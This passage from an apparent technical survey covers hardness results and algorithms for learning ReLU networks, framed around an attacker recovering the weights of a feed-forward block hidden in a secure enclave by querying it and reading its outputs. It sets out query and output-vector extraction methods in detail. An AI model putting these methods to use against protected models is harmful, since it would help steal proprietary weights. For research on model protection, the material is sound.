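To prove hardness, Qian starts from LWE examples with Gaussian errors. The rounding rule splits every possible vector of measurements uniquely into a label and a remainder whose own label is zero. If the errors were uniform over these remainders, rounding would remove them and leave an exact label. Gaussian errors aren't uniform over the remainders, and the reduction can't adjust them one by one because it has no access to their values. It therefore applies random linear maps and shifts to whole blocks of examples. The maps keep the public matrices uniformly random and, averaged over the random choice of maps, make the hidden errors almost uniform over the remainders.

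The parameters stay the same however many examples the learner collects. The result assumes that GapSVP and a related problem, SIVP, are hard for quantum computers. SIVP asks for n short independent vectors in a lattice. A Lean proof covers the reduction from these lattice problems to the pseudorandom labels.

Qian then shows that ReLU networks with two hidden layers, polynomial size and polynomially bounded weights can compute the labels. If the lattice assumption holds, no polynomial-time learner, even a quantum or improper one, can learn these networks from exact outputs. The difficulty is entirely computational, because exhaustive search could identify the secret from a number of examples proportional to its length.

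The inputs in this theorem are uniform on a finite grid, not Gaussian. A grid is closer than a Gaussian to activations stored in a few bits, but a real block's activations are neither uniform nor independent. Using the lift to extend the result to Gaussian inputs would normally add at least one hidden layer.

### Fast algorithms for small deep networks

These hardness results concern networks whose size grows with the input dimension d. Deeper networks with a fixed number of units can still be learned efficiently. In 2020, Chen, Klivans and Meka gave an algorithm for bias-free ReLU networks of any depth with Gaussian inputs. For a network of size k, it takes time g(k, ε) times a polynomial in d, where g grows at least exponentially with k.

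The algorithm keeps the examples with large outputs and averages xxᵀ over their inputs x. In a bias-free network, doubling the input doubles the output, so large outputs tend to come from inputs with a long projection onto the space spanned by the first layer's weight vectors. The leading eigenvectors of the average therefore point into this space. After finding all the important directions, the algorithm searches exhaustively for a network on the few coordinates along them. This search makes the running time exponential in the number of directions. A grid with ten points per direction has 100,000 points for five directions and 10⁶⁴ for 64.

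The algorithm needs only statistical queries, but it does not contradict the full SQ bound. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues point out that the networks in their lower bound have biases and a size that grows polynomially with d. Algorithms like this one could learn a shielded block with a handful of hidden units at any depth, but not one with thousands.

### The lattice assumptions after November 2026

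Most of these theorems depend on lattice problems. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers about lattices, with results found by an internal version of its Claude model. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper describes an attack and the other three support the security of lattice cryptography. Lean proofs accompany the papers.

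The attack concerns structured lattices. In plain LWE, all the entries of the public matrix are independent. To save space, practical systems build large parts of the matrix from a few short lists. A typical rule makes each row from the one before, turning (a, b, c, d) into (−d, a, b, c). Anthropic's algorithm exploits this structure, which the most practical earlier attacks essentially ignored, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

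For structured lattices made of k components of size n each, the algorithm takes quantum time n^(poly(k) · log n). When k is fixed, this is n^(O(log n)), where experts had expected exponential growth. These figures come from *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers who saw the results before publication. The panel estimates that breaking even the smallest standardised systems this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Anthropic told the panel that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack with ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured.

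The hardness theorems for networks use general lattices. A learner for the networks of Li and colleagues or Qian would solve GapSVP for every lattice, while the new attack works only for a special family. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Now It Can Be Told* that general LWE and lattice problems apparently remain unbroken. CIRG counts Anthropic's failure to improve the attacks on unstructured lattices, together with its supporting results, as meaningful evidence that those lattices are secure.

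| Source | Networks and inputs | Outputs | Assumption | Effect of the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One hidden layer, Gaussian | Small Gaussian noise | General lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | None |
| Daniely and Vardi | Three hidden layers, Gaussian | Exact | Local pseudorandom generators exist | None |
| Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, SQ bound | Two hidden layers, Gaussian | Exact | None, but the bound covers only SQ algorithms | None |
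| Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, cryptographic bound | Two hidden layers, Gaussian | Exact | LWR takes more than quasi-polynomial time | None |
| Qian | Two hidden layers, uniform grid | Exact | General lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | None |

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect these theorems either, because none of them assumes that a problem takes exponential time.

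Some related results do use structured lattices. Qian cites a 2021 theorem by Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram on learning shallow threshold circuits, which assumes that ring LWE, a structured version of LWE, is hard for quantum computers. The new algorithm is slower than polynomial, so it does not contradict that assumption, but it removes much of the reason to believe the assumption. The theorem of Chen and colleagues would be more sensitive to an attack of the same speed on unstructured problems. An ordinary algorithm that solved LWR in quasi-polynomial time would contradict that theorem's assumption as stated, but would not formally contradict the polynomial-time assumptions of Li and Qian.

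In August 2026, Daniel Simon posted a draft claiming a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. Oded Regev had shown two decades earlier that such an algorithm could solve certain general lattice problems. After Simon's draft appeared, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry published a theorem that appears to rule out his approach. Simon responded with a revised version in October, and the three have not withdrawn their theorem.

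A quantum attack on general lattices would weaken the evidence from GapSVP, because the reductions from GapSVP to LWE used here are quantum, but it would not give ordinary computers a way to learn these networks. The steps from LWE to the networks are classical. For continuous LWE, this follows from a 2022 reduction by Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan. An efficient learner on an ordinary computer would therefore still break LWE on an ordinary computer, and nobody has found a way to do that.

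On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, but said the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the new post-quantum standards. Some hardness theorems allow a choice of assumption. The theorem by Chen and colleagues for learners with query access, for example, can use either LWE or the older decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. Quantum computers could already break Diffie–Hellman in principle, so LWE is the safer choice.

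## What changes when the learner sees whole output vectors or chooses the inputs

Most of the theorems so far assume that the target network outputs a single number and that its inputs are random. A real shielded block returns a vector for each input, often with thousands of entries. An attacker who controls the unprotected processor can also send the block any input, because the enclave can't distinguish a fabricated activation from a real one without recomputing the earlier layers. Seeing whole output vectors makes some hard learning problems easy, and so does choosing the inputs.

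### How a second output separates two units

With m outputs, a one-hidden-layer network without biases has the form

y = A ReLU(Wx).

The rows of W are the k weight vectors, and A is an m × k matrix of output weights. Column i of A contains unit i's weight in each of the m outputs.

Take two units, h₁ = ReLU(w₁ · x) and h₂ = ReLU(w₂ · x), and two outputs:

- y₁ = h₁ + h₂
- y₂ = h₁ + 2h₂

Suppose a network has two ReLU units, h₁ and h₂, and outputs y₁ = h₁ + h₂ and y₂ = h₁ + 2h₂. If the learner sees only y₁ = 3, it can't tell whether the first unit, the second or both produced it. If it sees both outputs, it can compute h₁ = 2y₁ − y₂ and h₂ = y₂ − y₁. Each is a single ReLU, so the learner can find its weight vector by solving linear equations on the examples where it is positive.

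The learner doesn't know A, so it has to find these combinations from the data. One way is to use the direction of the output vector y. When only the first unit is active, y is a multiple of (1, 1), and when only the second is active, it is a multiple of (1, 2). When both are active, the direction lies in between and varies from example to example. The learner can therefore identify a column of A from two outputs that are exact multiples of each other. If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and the inputs are Gaussian, each unit is active alone on a quarter of the inputs.

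One algorithm in *Learning Two Layer Rectified Neural Networks in Polynomial Time* (Bakshi, Jayaram and Woodruff, 2018) uses this idea. It works with fewer outputs than units if the weight vectors are linearly independent and no column of A is a non-negative multiple of another. But its running time is exponential in k. With 64 perpendicular weight vectors, for example, a given unit is the only active one on just one input in 2⁶⁴.

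### Recovering both matrices in polynomial time

Bakshi and colleagues also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where A and W both have rank k, which requires at least k outputs and at least k inputs. The inputs must be Gaussian, with any covariance of full rank. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Estimate the hidden activations roughly, for example with a tensor decomposition.
2. For each unit, use the estimate to identify the examples on which it is inactive. Then find a combination u for which u · y is zero on all of those examples.
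3. Solve linear equations for the unit's weight vector.

In the two-unit example, y is a multiple of (1, 2) whenever the first unit is inactive. Solving u · (1, 2) = 0 gives u = (2, −1), up to scale, and this combination of outputs isolates the first unit. The estimate only has to be good enough to show on which examples the unit is inactive, because the linear equations then give the exact answer. The number of examples needed is polynomial in d, m and the condition numbers of A and W, and does not depend on the desired accuracy.

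If the outputs contain noise, u · y is no longer exactly zero on the inactive examples. For independent noise with mean zero and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, Bakshi and colleagues recover the weights to accuracy ε in time that is also polynomial in 1/ε. The noise-free method depends only on the zeros, so it extends to the squared ReLU and similar functions, but not to GELU or SiLU, which are nonzero for negative inputs.

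Full rank helps even when the inputs are arbitrary. If the recorded outputs have rank k, an algorithm by Bakshi and colleagues fits n examples exactly in time n^(O(k)) times a polynomial in m and d. For a single output, trying all activation patterns takes time up to about n^(dk). If the outputs have rank below k, exact fitting is NP-hard even for two units.

Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Two-layer Neural Networks with Symmetric Inputs*, removed the Gaussian assumption. Their algorithm requires only that x and −x are equally likely, along with some rank conditions. To see how it works, consider any combination of the outputs,

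u · y = c₁ReLU(w₁ · x) + … + cₖReLU(wₖ · x),

and let ℓ(x) be the same sum without the ReLUs. Because the inputs are symmetric, ℓ is twice the best linear fit to u · y, so the learner can calculate it. Now consider the product

(u · y)(u · y − ℓ(x)).

If only one coefficient cᵢ is nonzero, the product is zero at every input, because one of the factors is zero on each side of the unit's boundary. If several are nonzero, each pair of units i and j adds cᵢcⱼ times a positive quantity to the product on inputs where exactly one of the two is active.

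In the two-unit example, c₁ = u₁ + u₂ and c₂ = u₁ + 2u₂. For Gaussian inputs and perpendicular weight vectors, the average of the product is

(u₁ + u₂)(u₁ + 2u₂)/π = (u₁² + 3u₁u₂ + 2u₂²)/π.

The learner can estimate the three coefficients of this quadratic from data and factor it. The quadratic is zero at u = (1, −1) and u = (2, −1), the two combinations that each isolate one unit.

With more units, contributions from different pairs can cancel in a single average. Ge and colleagues therefore also multiply the product by each xᵢxⱼ before averaging, which gives about d²/2 different equations. They make these equations linear by treating each uᵢuⱼ as a separate unknown, then use an eigenvector calculation to find the individual vectors u.

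The method works when A, W and the input covariance have full rank, there are at least k inputs and k outputs, and the pairs of units contribute linearly independent terms to the equations. A small random perturbation of the weights and the input distribution is enough to satisfy the rank conditions. The outputs can be noisy if the noise has mean zero and is independent of the input. In experiments with 32 inputs, 32 units, 32 outputs and random orthonormal weight matrices, the method recovered both matrices from a few times as many examples as the network has weights (2,048).

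Later work by Awasthi and colleagues shows that a single output is enough to recover linearly independent weight vectors when the inputs are Gaussian. Their result also allows biases, which neither vector-output theorem does. The main advantages of vector outputs are that recovery is exact when the data is clean and that the inputs need not be Gaussian.

Neither theorem covers the feed-forward block with 4,096 inputs and outputs and 11,008 hidden units. Its output matrix has rank at most 4,096, far below k = 11,008. Activations after a ReLU are not symmetric either, although an attacker who can choose inputs could make the inputs symmetric by submitting −x along with every recorded x.

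### When extra outputs do not help

Suppose every output is a multiple of one function f, so that A has rank one. The learner sees f(x), 2f(x), −f(x) and so on, but it could have calculated the rest from the first. Any algorithm that learns such networks from output vectors can therefore learn f from a single output, if we first multiply each recorded number by the known factors. So all the scalar lower bounds still apply, including those for correlational queries and those based on cryptography.

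A higher rank doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the first output comes from a hard network with 1,000 units, and each of the other 4,095 outputs comes from a separate unit whose weights the learner already knows. The matrix A then has rank 4,096, but the learner could have computed the other outputs itself, so they give no information about the first. Rank k does help, because each unit then has a combination of outputs that isolates it. This rules out the cancellation in the alternating networks.

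### Choosing inputs for a single unit

Choosing the inputs helps even with a single ReLU, if its bias is strongly negative. The earlier example with 1,000 input coordinates and a bias of −2 took about 44,000 random examples. A learner that chooses its inputs needs about 44 tries to find one that activates the unit, and can then make the remaining 1,000 queries close to that point, where the unit is still active.

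Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2026) proved in *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* that a similar reduction is possible when the outputs only approximately follow a ReLU. If the best-fitting ReLU is active on a fraction p of inputs, their algorithm needs roughly d + 1/p queries, up to logarithmic factors, to achieve an error of at most a constant times the smallest possible error, plus ε.

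The learner must be able to construct its own inputs to gain much from choosing them. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma also considered a learner that draws m random inputs and chooses which to label. Even with noiseless outputs, it needs about d/(p log m) labels, nearly as many as with random examples unless m is larger than any polynomial in d. An attacker therefore gains little by choosing among the activations that the device produces in normal use.

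### Finding every hidden unit along a line

*Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that learns every ReLU network with one hidden layer. The network can have biases, output weights of either sign and any number of units. The running time is polynomial in d, k, 1/ε and bounds on the weights and biases.

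The algorithm restricts the network to a random line. Along the line, the output is a piecewise-linear function of one variable, and its slope changes wherever the line crosses a unit's boundary. For example, take

f(x) = 2 ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3)

and move along the line x = (t, 0). The learner can measure the gradient at any point with d + 1 nearby queries, as long as no boundary lies between them:

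| Part of the line | Gradient of f | Change from the previous part |
|---|---|---|
| t < 1 | (0, 0) | |
| 1 < t < 3 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| t > 3 | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Each change in the gradient equals a unit's weight vector times its output weight, up to sign. The position of the change gives the unit's bias. The sign depends on whether the line enters or leaves the side where the unit is active, but a final linear fit corrects any wrong choice of sign, as in the tensor methods.

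This method works well if the boundaries are easy to find. Earlier attacks used binary search: if the gradients at the two ends of an interval differ, there must be a boundary in between. But binary search can miss a small bump such as

ReLU(x − a) − 2 ReLU(x − a − δ/2) + ReLU(x − a − δ),

which is zero except on an interval of length δ. The gradients at the ends and the middle of a long interval are usually all zero, so the learner doesn't know where to look. It has to try about 1/δ points. Missing a bump near the origin costs a prediction error of about δ³/30, so finding every bump that matters at error 10⁻⁶ takes a spacing of about 0.03. A thousandfold reduction in the error requires ten times as many queries.

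No fixed list of inputs can identify every ReLU network exactly. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) proves that for any finite list of numbers between 0 and 1, two different networks with three hidden units give the same outputs on the whole list, because a bump in the function can always fit between two neighbouring points. Approximate identification is still possible, though.

Chen, Klivans and Meka therefore divide the line into equal intervals and measure the gradient at the middle of each. The differences between these measurements give a list of candidate units. If two boundaries fall into the same interval, the learner sees only their combined effect. They prove that on a random line, this happens mainly when the units are very similar, and that a much smaller network can approximate a cluster of similar units. One representative per cluster is then enough. The algorithm then uses linear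 regression to find the best combination of the candidates.

This algorithm also learns the families that are hard for gradient descent. In an alternating network, the low-degree averages that would reveal the plane cancel out, but the algorithm can still find the individual boundaries by querying points along a line. It can do the same for the triangle wave that Li and colleagues used to prove hardness from random examples. In the version with 512 inputs and 1,090 units, the slope changes are typically about 0.25 apart along a random line. Random examples almost never include several points on the same short line segment, so a passive learner can't measure these changes directly.

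The original hardness proof for the wave relies on noisy outputs, and a newer query algorithm tolerates small errors. This algorithm, from *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* (Liu, 2025), learns sums of the form σ₁(v₁ · x) + … + σₙ(vₙ · x). Each unit can have its own unknown nonlinearity, and there can be more units than input coordinates. The nonlinearities must not change too fast, the directions vᵢ must be separated, and the output errors must be below some inverse polynomial.

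Liu's algorithm relies on the fact that the Fourier transform of a function of v · x is concentrated on the line through the origin in direction v. It starts with large regions of frequency space, uses queries to estimate which ones contain a significant part of the function, and subdivides only those. The theorem covers GELU, SiLU and even a rapidly oscillating cosine. It does not cover the gated units used in many language models, because their output depends on two directions, u · x and v · x.

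### Combining chosen inputs with whole output vectors

An attacker who can choose inputs and see whole output vectors learns more from each boundary. In the two-unit example, crossing the second unit's boundary changes the gradient of y₁ by w₂ and the gradient of y₂ by 2w₂. Stacking the two changes gives a matrix of rank one, the column (1, 2) times the row w₂. Factoring this matrix gives a column of A as well as the weight vector, up to scale and sign.

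In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) use this structure to improve numerical accuracy. Every output provides another noisy measurement of the same weight vector, and a singular value decomposition combines these measurements without extra queries. In their experiments, this recovered the weights more accurately than a single-output attack, especially with 32-bit arithmetic. Some further refinements became unreliable at lower precision because rounding made it harder to tell whether two points lie on the same side of every boundary. The polynomial-time theorems usually assume exact outputs or very small errors, so they don't guarantee success on activations stored in 16 bits.

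### A second hidden layer

*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) extended exact reconstruction to two hidden layers. For one hidden layer with d inputs and k units, its algorithm reproduces the function at every input using on the order of kd + k log(1/δ) queries, where δ measures how far the network is from special positions such as coinciding boundaries. The kd term equals the number of hidden-layer weights, which is 32,768 for 512 inputs and 64 units.

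With two hidden layers, the learner first has to work out which layer each boundary belongs to. A first-layer unit's boundary is flat, while a second-layer unit's boundary can bend where it crosses a first-layer one. After recovering the first layer, the learner can calculate an input that produces any non-negative activations it chooses. It can therefore query the second layer directly, which leaves a problem with only one hidden layer.

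The theorem requires three conditions:

- The weights are in general position, which a tiny random perturbation ensures.
- The first hidden layer has at most d units.
- Changing any single first-layer activation always changes the output.

Daniely and Granot show that most networks meet the last condition if the second hidden layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first. If a network doesn't meet the condition, its output might not reveal a first-layer boundary at the points the learner queries. Their algorithm runs in time polynomial in d, both widths and log(1/δ).

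### Deeper polynomial networks

The most recent positive result for deeper networks replaces the ReLU with the nonlinearity tᵖ, where p is even and at least 4. In *Beyond Overparameterization*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recover all the weights of such networks. Their theorem requires layers that have no biases and become narrower towards the output, non-negative weights after the first layer, well-conditioned weight matrices, and a gap between certain eigenvalues.

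Under these conditions the network is a convex function of its input, so the inputs whose output is below a given threshold form a convex set. The learner can sample uniformly from this set with standard methods. It then calculates one matrix from the sampled points and another from the gradients at those points, and recovers the first layer's weights from the joint eigenvectors of the two matrices. The learner inverts that layer to get query access to the next one, and repeats the procedure.

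With L layers, counting the output layer, the number of queries is about d^(L² + O(L)) for fixed accuracy. Fitting the network as a general polynomial would take about d^(p^(L−1)) examples, whose exponent grows exponentially with depth. The query bound is still too large for practical use. With two hidden layers (L = 3) and d = 512 inputs, d^(L²) alone is about 2 × 10²⁴.

### Why queries do not make every network learnable

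Some networks that are hard to learn from random examples become easy with queries. In the construction by Chen, Gollakota and colleagues from learning with rounding (LWR), the label shows which of four equal intervals, numbered 0 to 3, contains a · s modulo 16, where s is the secret. A learner that chooses a can recover all of s with two queries per coordinate. Setting coordinate i of a to 1 and the others to 0 gives the interval that contains sᵢ. Setting coordinate i to 4 instead gives the remainder of sᵢ after division by 4. For sᵢ = 11, the two labels are 2 and 3, and 4 · 2 + 3 = 11.

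Chen, Gollakota and colleagues proved hardness against queries by using pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random even to someone who chooses the inputs. Daniely and Vardi's lift from bits to Gaussian inputs, which adds two hidden layers, also works with queries. When the learner asks for the output at a point z, we can query the original function at the signs of z and calculate the network's output from the result. An efficient learner for the lifted networks would therefore predict the pseudorandom function, which is impossible if the cryptographic assumption holds.

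The depth depends on the assumption. Under the decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption, networks with four hidden layers can compute pseudorandom functions of bits, so the lifted networks have six hidden layers. Under the learning with errors (LWE) assumption, the depth is an unspecified constant. In both cases, no polynomial-time learner can reduce the prediction error to 1/16 on every network in the class.

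The theorem is consistent with the algorithm of Tang and colleagues, because their networks are convex and so can't oscillate like a pseudorandom function. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues leave open the case of ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer but fewer than their proof requires. They expect that a complete answer would require finding the shallowest circuits that can compute pseudorandom functions, a long-standing problem in complexity theory.

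The table summarises the results for ReLU networks whose size can grow polynomially with d. "Hard" means that, under the relevant cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm learns every network in the class.

| Hidden layers | Random inputs, one output | Random inputs, whole output vectors | Chosen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Polynomial for positive output weights without biases (Diakonikolas and colleagues, October 2026) or linearly independent weight vectors (Awasthi and colleagues); hard with slight noise (Li and colleagues); open in general for exact outputs | Polynomial if A and W have rank k and the inputs are suitable (Bakshi and colleagues; Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues); otherwise the scalar hardness results can apply | Polynomial for every network (Chen, Klivans and Meka) |
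| Two | Hard (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues) | Hard in general | Polynomial under three conditions (Daniely and Granot); open in general |
| Three to five | Hard | Hard in general | Open in general |
| Six or more | Hard | Hard in general | Hard under DDH; hard from some constant depth under LWE (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues) |

A shielded block's relevant depth is the number of consecutive hidden layers between two points where the attacker can read or change activations. If every feed-forward block returns its output to the unprotected processor, the attacker can treat each block as a separate network with one hidden layer. If several consecutive layers stay inside the enclave, the attacker can't access the activations between them and must learn a deeper network, which is further down the table.

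## Why typical networks are easier to fit than the hardest ones

Theorists designed the networks in the preceding sections to be hard to learn, either by making the low-degree parts of the units cancel or by putting a cryptographic puzzle in the weights. Ordinary training is not designed to produce either feature, and regression often fits ordinary networks well. The proposed explanations concern the target's weights, the width of the learner's network, the order in which training learns the parts of the target, and the inputs, but none holds in every setting.

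### Random weights prevent cancellation but not circuits

Cancellation needs a precise balance between units, which random weights almost never have. In the 64-unit alternating network, changing each output weight by a random 1% produces a change larger than the original function. Smoothed analysis formalizes this. An adversary picks any network, Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ shifts every weight and bias, and the learner has to succeed on the shifted network in time polynomial in the network's size, 1/ε and 1/τ. With one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, the noise makes this possible by moving the weights into general position, where the tensor algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues works.

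In *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, however, Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) proved that ReLU networks with two hidden layers and a further ReLU on the output remain hard to learn after such noise is added, even when the outputs are exact and the inputs are Gaussian. Like the 2021 result of Daniely and Vardi, the theorem assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist.

The hard network in their proof works like a digital circuit with safety margins. A public list states which few bits of the secret determine each output bit of the generator, and the Gaussian input encodes this choice. For an n-bit secret, a coordinate counts as 0 if it falls below a threshold, which happens with probability 1/n, and as 1 otherwise. Units in the second hidden layer then run three checks:

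- whether the generator outputs 1
- whether the input fails to encode a valid choice
- whether any coordinate lies too close to the threshold

If a check fires, at least one of its units receives an input of 2 or more; otherwise, all its units receive −1 or less and output zero. The network returns ReLU(1 − the sum of these units' outputs), so it outputs 1 if no check fires and 0 otherwise, except on a narrow band of inputs near the threshold.

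Small noise shifts each unit's input by at most 1/2. The inputs in the two cases therefore stay above 3/2 and below −1/2, so every unit fires or stays off as before. The reduction can also label examples without access to the shifted weights that depend on the secret, because the output is zero if any unit with those weights fires, whatever its exact weights, and these units contribute nothing if none fires.

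A corollary extends the result to networks whose weight matrices are all well conditioned. But the noise in the theorem can be tiny compared with the weights, which may be as large as n³, so it removes exact coincidences and leaves the circuit intact. General position alone therefore doesn't make deeper networks easy to learn, though nothing in the theorem suggests that ordinary training produces such circuits.

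Daniely and colleagues also considered binary inputs whose coordinates are 0 with probability 1/√d and 1 otherwise. Under the same assumption, networks with one hidden layer and a ReLU on the output remain hard to learn on these inputs, even after Gaussian noise is added to both the inputs and the weights.

### How depth makes random networks harder

We can also draw all the weights at random instead of shifting an adversary's network. Das, Gollapudi and colleagues (2019) did this in *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* for sign units, whose output is 1 or −1. A random layer of these units pushes similar inputs apart. If two inputs have cosine c, their outputs have cosine (2/π) arcsin c on average. A pair that starts with cosine 0.9 reaches about 0.14 after five layers and 0.015 after ten.

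When two inputs are nearly perpendicular, a random network's outputs on them are nearly independent, so no fixed function can correlate with many of these networks. Das and colleagues showed that the average squared correlation falls exponentially with depth. Statistical query (SQ) algorithms therefore can't learn these networks efficiently when their depth grows faster than log d. A linear predictor nearly matches this limit, with a correlation of about 0.8 to the power of the depth.

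They conjectured the result for ReLU but did not prove it. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (Agarwal, Awasthi and Kale, 2020) proves a version for all the standard nonlinearities, after shifting and scaling each to have mean zero and variance one on Gaussian inputs. For nearly perpendicular inputs, each layer then multiplies the cosine of the angle between them by the square of the nonlinearity's degree-1 Hermite coefficient. That square is 2/π ≈ 0.64 for sign units and about 0.73 for the shifted and scaled ReLU.

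| Layers | Remaining share of a small cosine, sign | Remaining share, shifted ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 0.00012 | 0.0020 |
| 50 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

Ignoring constants, the lower bound rules out a learner only if its number of queries times the examples per query is below the inverse of these shares. For the shifted ReLU, that threshold is about 500 at 20 layers and 5 million at 50, so the bound rules out few practical learners for networks with fewer than several dozen layers.

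In experiments, training failed much earlier. Das and colleagues generated 10 million examples from each of several random networks with 512 inputs, 50 units per layer and 2 to 20 layers. They gave the student networks the target's architecture but not its weights. They scored each student by the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Scores were close to 1 for shallow targets and fell to 0.5 as depth increased. With sigmoid units, the score was still 0.95 at depth 11, then dropped sharply. Doubling the students' width did not improve the scores.

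These experiments used yes-or-no labels, whereas an attacker records numerical values. The shift to mean zero also matters, because without it the outputs of a deep random network bunch together and the function becomes trivial to learn. However, many models normalise activations between layers, and Agarwal and colleagues show that with batch normalisation in every layer, shifting and scaling the nonlinearity makes no difference to the output. An enclave that hides twenty consecutive layers might therefore benefit from depth if the trained weights resembled random ones, but a block with one or two hidden layers would not.

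### Extra width and local minima

Training can stall at a spurious local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error although a better solution exists elsewhere. A student with more hidden units than the target often avoids this. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, point out that a student with as many hidden units as examples can usually fit the data even if its hidden weights are random, because only the output weights then need training, which is a convex problem.

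Such a large network overfits, but moderate extra width also helped in their experiment. The target had 150 inputs and 60 random ReLU units, and the students had 60, 120, 240 or 480 units. The wider students converged much faster.

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, counted how often training got stuck. Each target network was a sum of k ReLU units with perpendicular, unit-length weight vectors. Gradient descent minimised the exact prediction error for Gaussian inputs, so the failures were not caused by a shortage of data. For each pair of target and trained network widths up to 20, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts and used a computer-assisted proof to confirm that the stuck runs had reached real local minima.

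| Units in the target | Stuck, same width | Stuck, one extra unit | Stuck, two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | 0% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% | 0% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0% |

One extra unit helps less as the target grows, so two may not be enough for targets with hundreds of units.

The stuck runs still came close to the target. In one local minimum for k = 6, five student units nearly match five target units but lean slightly towards the sixth target unit, while the last student unit points partly away from that sixth unit. For k = 20, the average squared error at the local minima was about 0.066, or 1% of the target's variance, compared with 27% for the best linear function. An attacker who only needs approximate outputs could accept such a copy.

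Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved that adding units can turn symmetric local minima of this kind into saddle points, where moving in some direction lowers the loss. Removing less symmetric minima this way takes more added units.

Adding units to the student does not always remove spurious local minima. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives a target with two inputs and three units of equal size, whose weight vectors point at 0°, 150° and 240°. Every student with three or more units has a spurious local minimum on this target. To get one for a wider student, we take the three-unit student's spurious minimum and split a particular unit into several copies with the same direction. This doesn't change the function, and no small movement of the copies lowers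 the error.

Since ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2, a ReLU network is a sum of absolute values plus a linear function. In an ordinary student, the same weights have to match both parts at once. Adding a trainable linear function of the input to the student removes this constraint. The added function can correct any mismatch in the linear part, so the other weights only have to match the absolute values.

Zimmermann and colleagues proved that adding the extra term to the student leaves no spurious minimum with non-negative output weights. The theorem requires a target with positive output weights and all its weight vectors in one plane, and a student at least as wide as the target. They conjecture that the weight vectors need not lie in one plane. An attacker needs only d additional weights for the extra term, which gives the student almost the same form as the predictor in the October 2026 algorithm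 of Diakonikolas and colleagues.

These theorems describe the error surface but not how training moves across it. In the larger tests by Barbier and colleagues, a student network with 500 units still got stuck when learning a target network with 100 units.

### Recovering the weights from wide students

A wide student that fits perfectly also contains the target's weights, mixed with redundant units. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) extracts these weights by training several wide students on the same target and comparing their units. Redundant units differ between students, so weight vectors that recur across students belong to the target. The method merges each group of matching units into one and fine-tunes the resulting smaller network. For deeper targets, it recovers the network one layer at a time.

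One test of the method used 150 artificial targets designed to be difficult, with 2 to 8 hidden units and 2 to 32 inputs. Many of the units had parallel boundaries. For one target with four units, none of 20 student networks of the same width reached zero error, but the method reconstructed the target exactly from students at least twice as wide. With students four times as wide, it recovered 118 of the 150 targets, 111 of them with exactly the right number of units. Targets with at least as many units as inputs were the hardest. Feed-forward blocks in language models usually have this shape, although they also have many outputs.

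Martinelli and colleagues then recovered small image classifiers, again with students four times as wide. The table lists some of the results, with the average cosine distance between recovered and true weight vectors converted to an angle.

| Images | Nonlinearity | True units | Recovered units per true unit | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ReLU | 64 | 1.12 | 1.7° |
| MNIST | GELU | 64 | 1.08 | 1.0° |
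| MNIST | Sigmoid | 256 | 1.08 | 1.6° |
| FashionMNIST | Softplus | 64 | 1.28 | 3.1° |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 64 | 1.92 | 4.0° |
| CIFAR-10 | Softplus | 64 | 1.06 | 9.6° |

They also reconstructed a classifier with three hidden layers of 30 units, but the reconstruction had four extra units in the last layer. The main obstacle to reconstructing larger networks is the computing time needed to reach a very low error.

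Extra width can become a disadvantage at very low errors. *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (2023) proves that when the target is a single ReLU, even one redundant unit slows convergence exponentially. To see why, suppose the student has two units whose weight vectors add up to the correct one but differ in direction by a small angle θ. The student is wrong only where one unit is active and the other isn't. This happens on a share of inputs proportional to θ, and the error there is also proportional to θ, so the average squared error is proportional to θ³.

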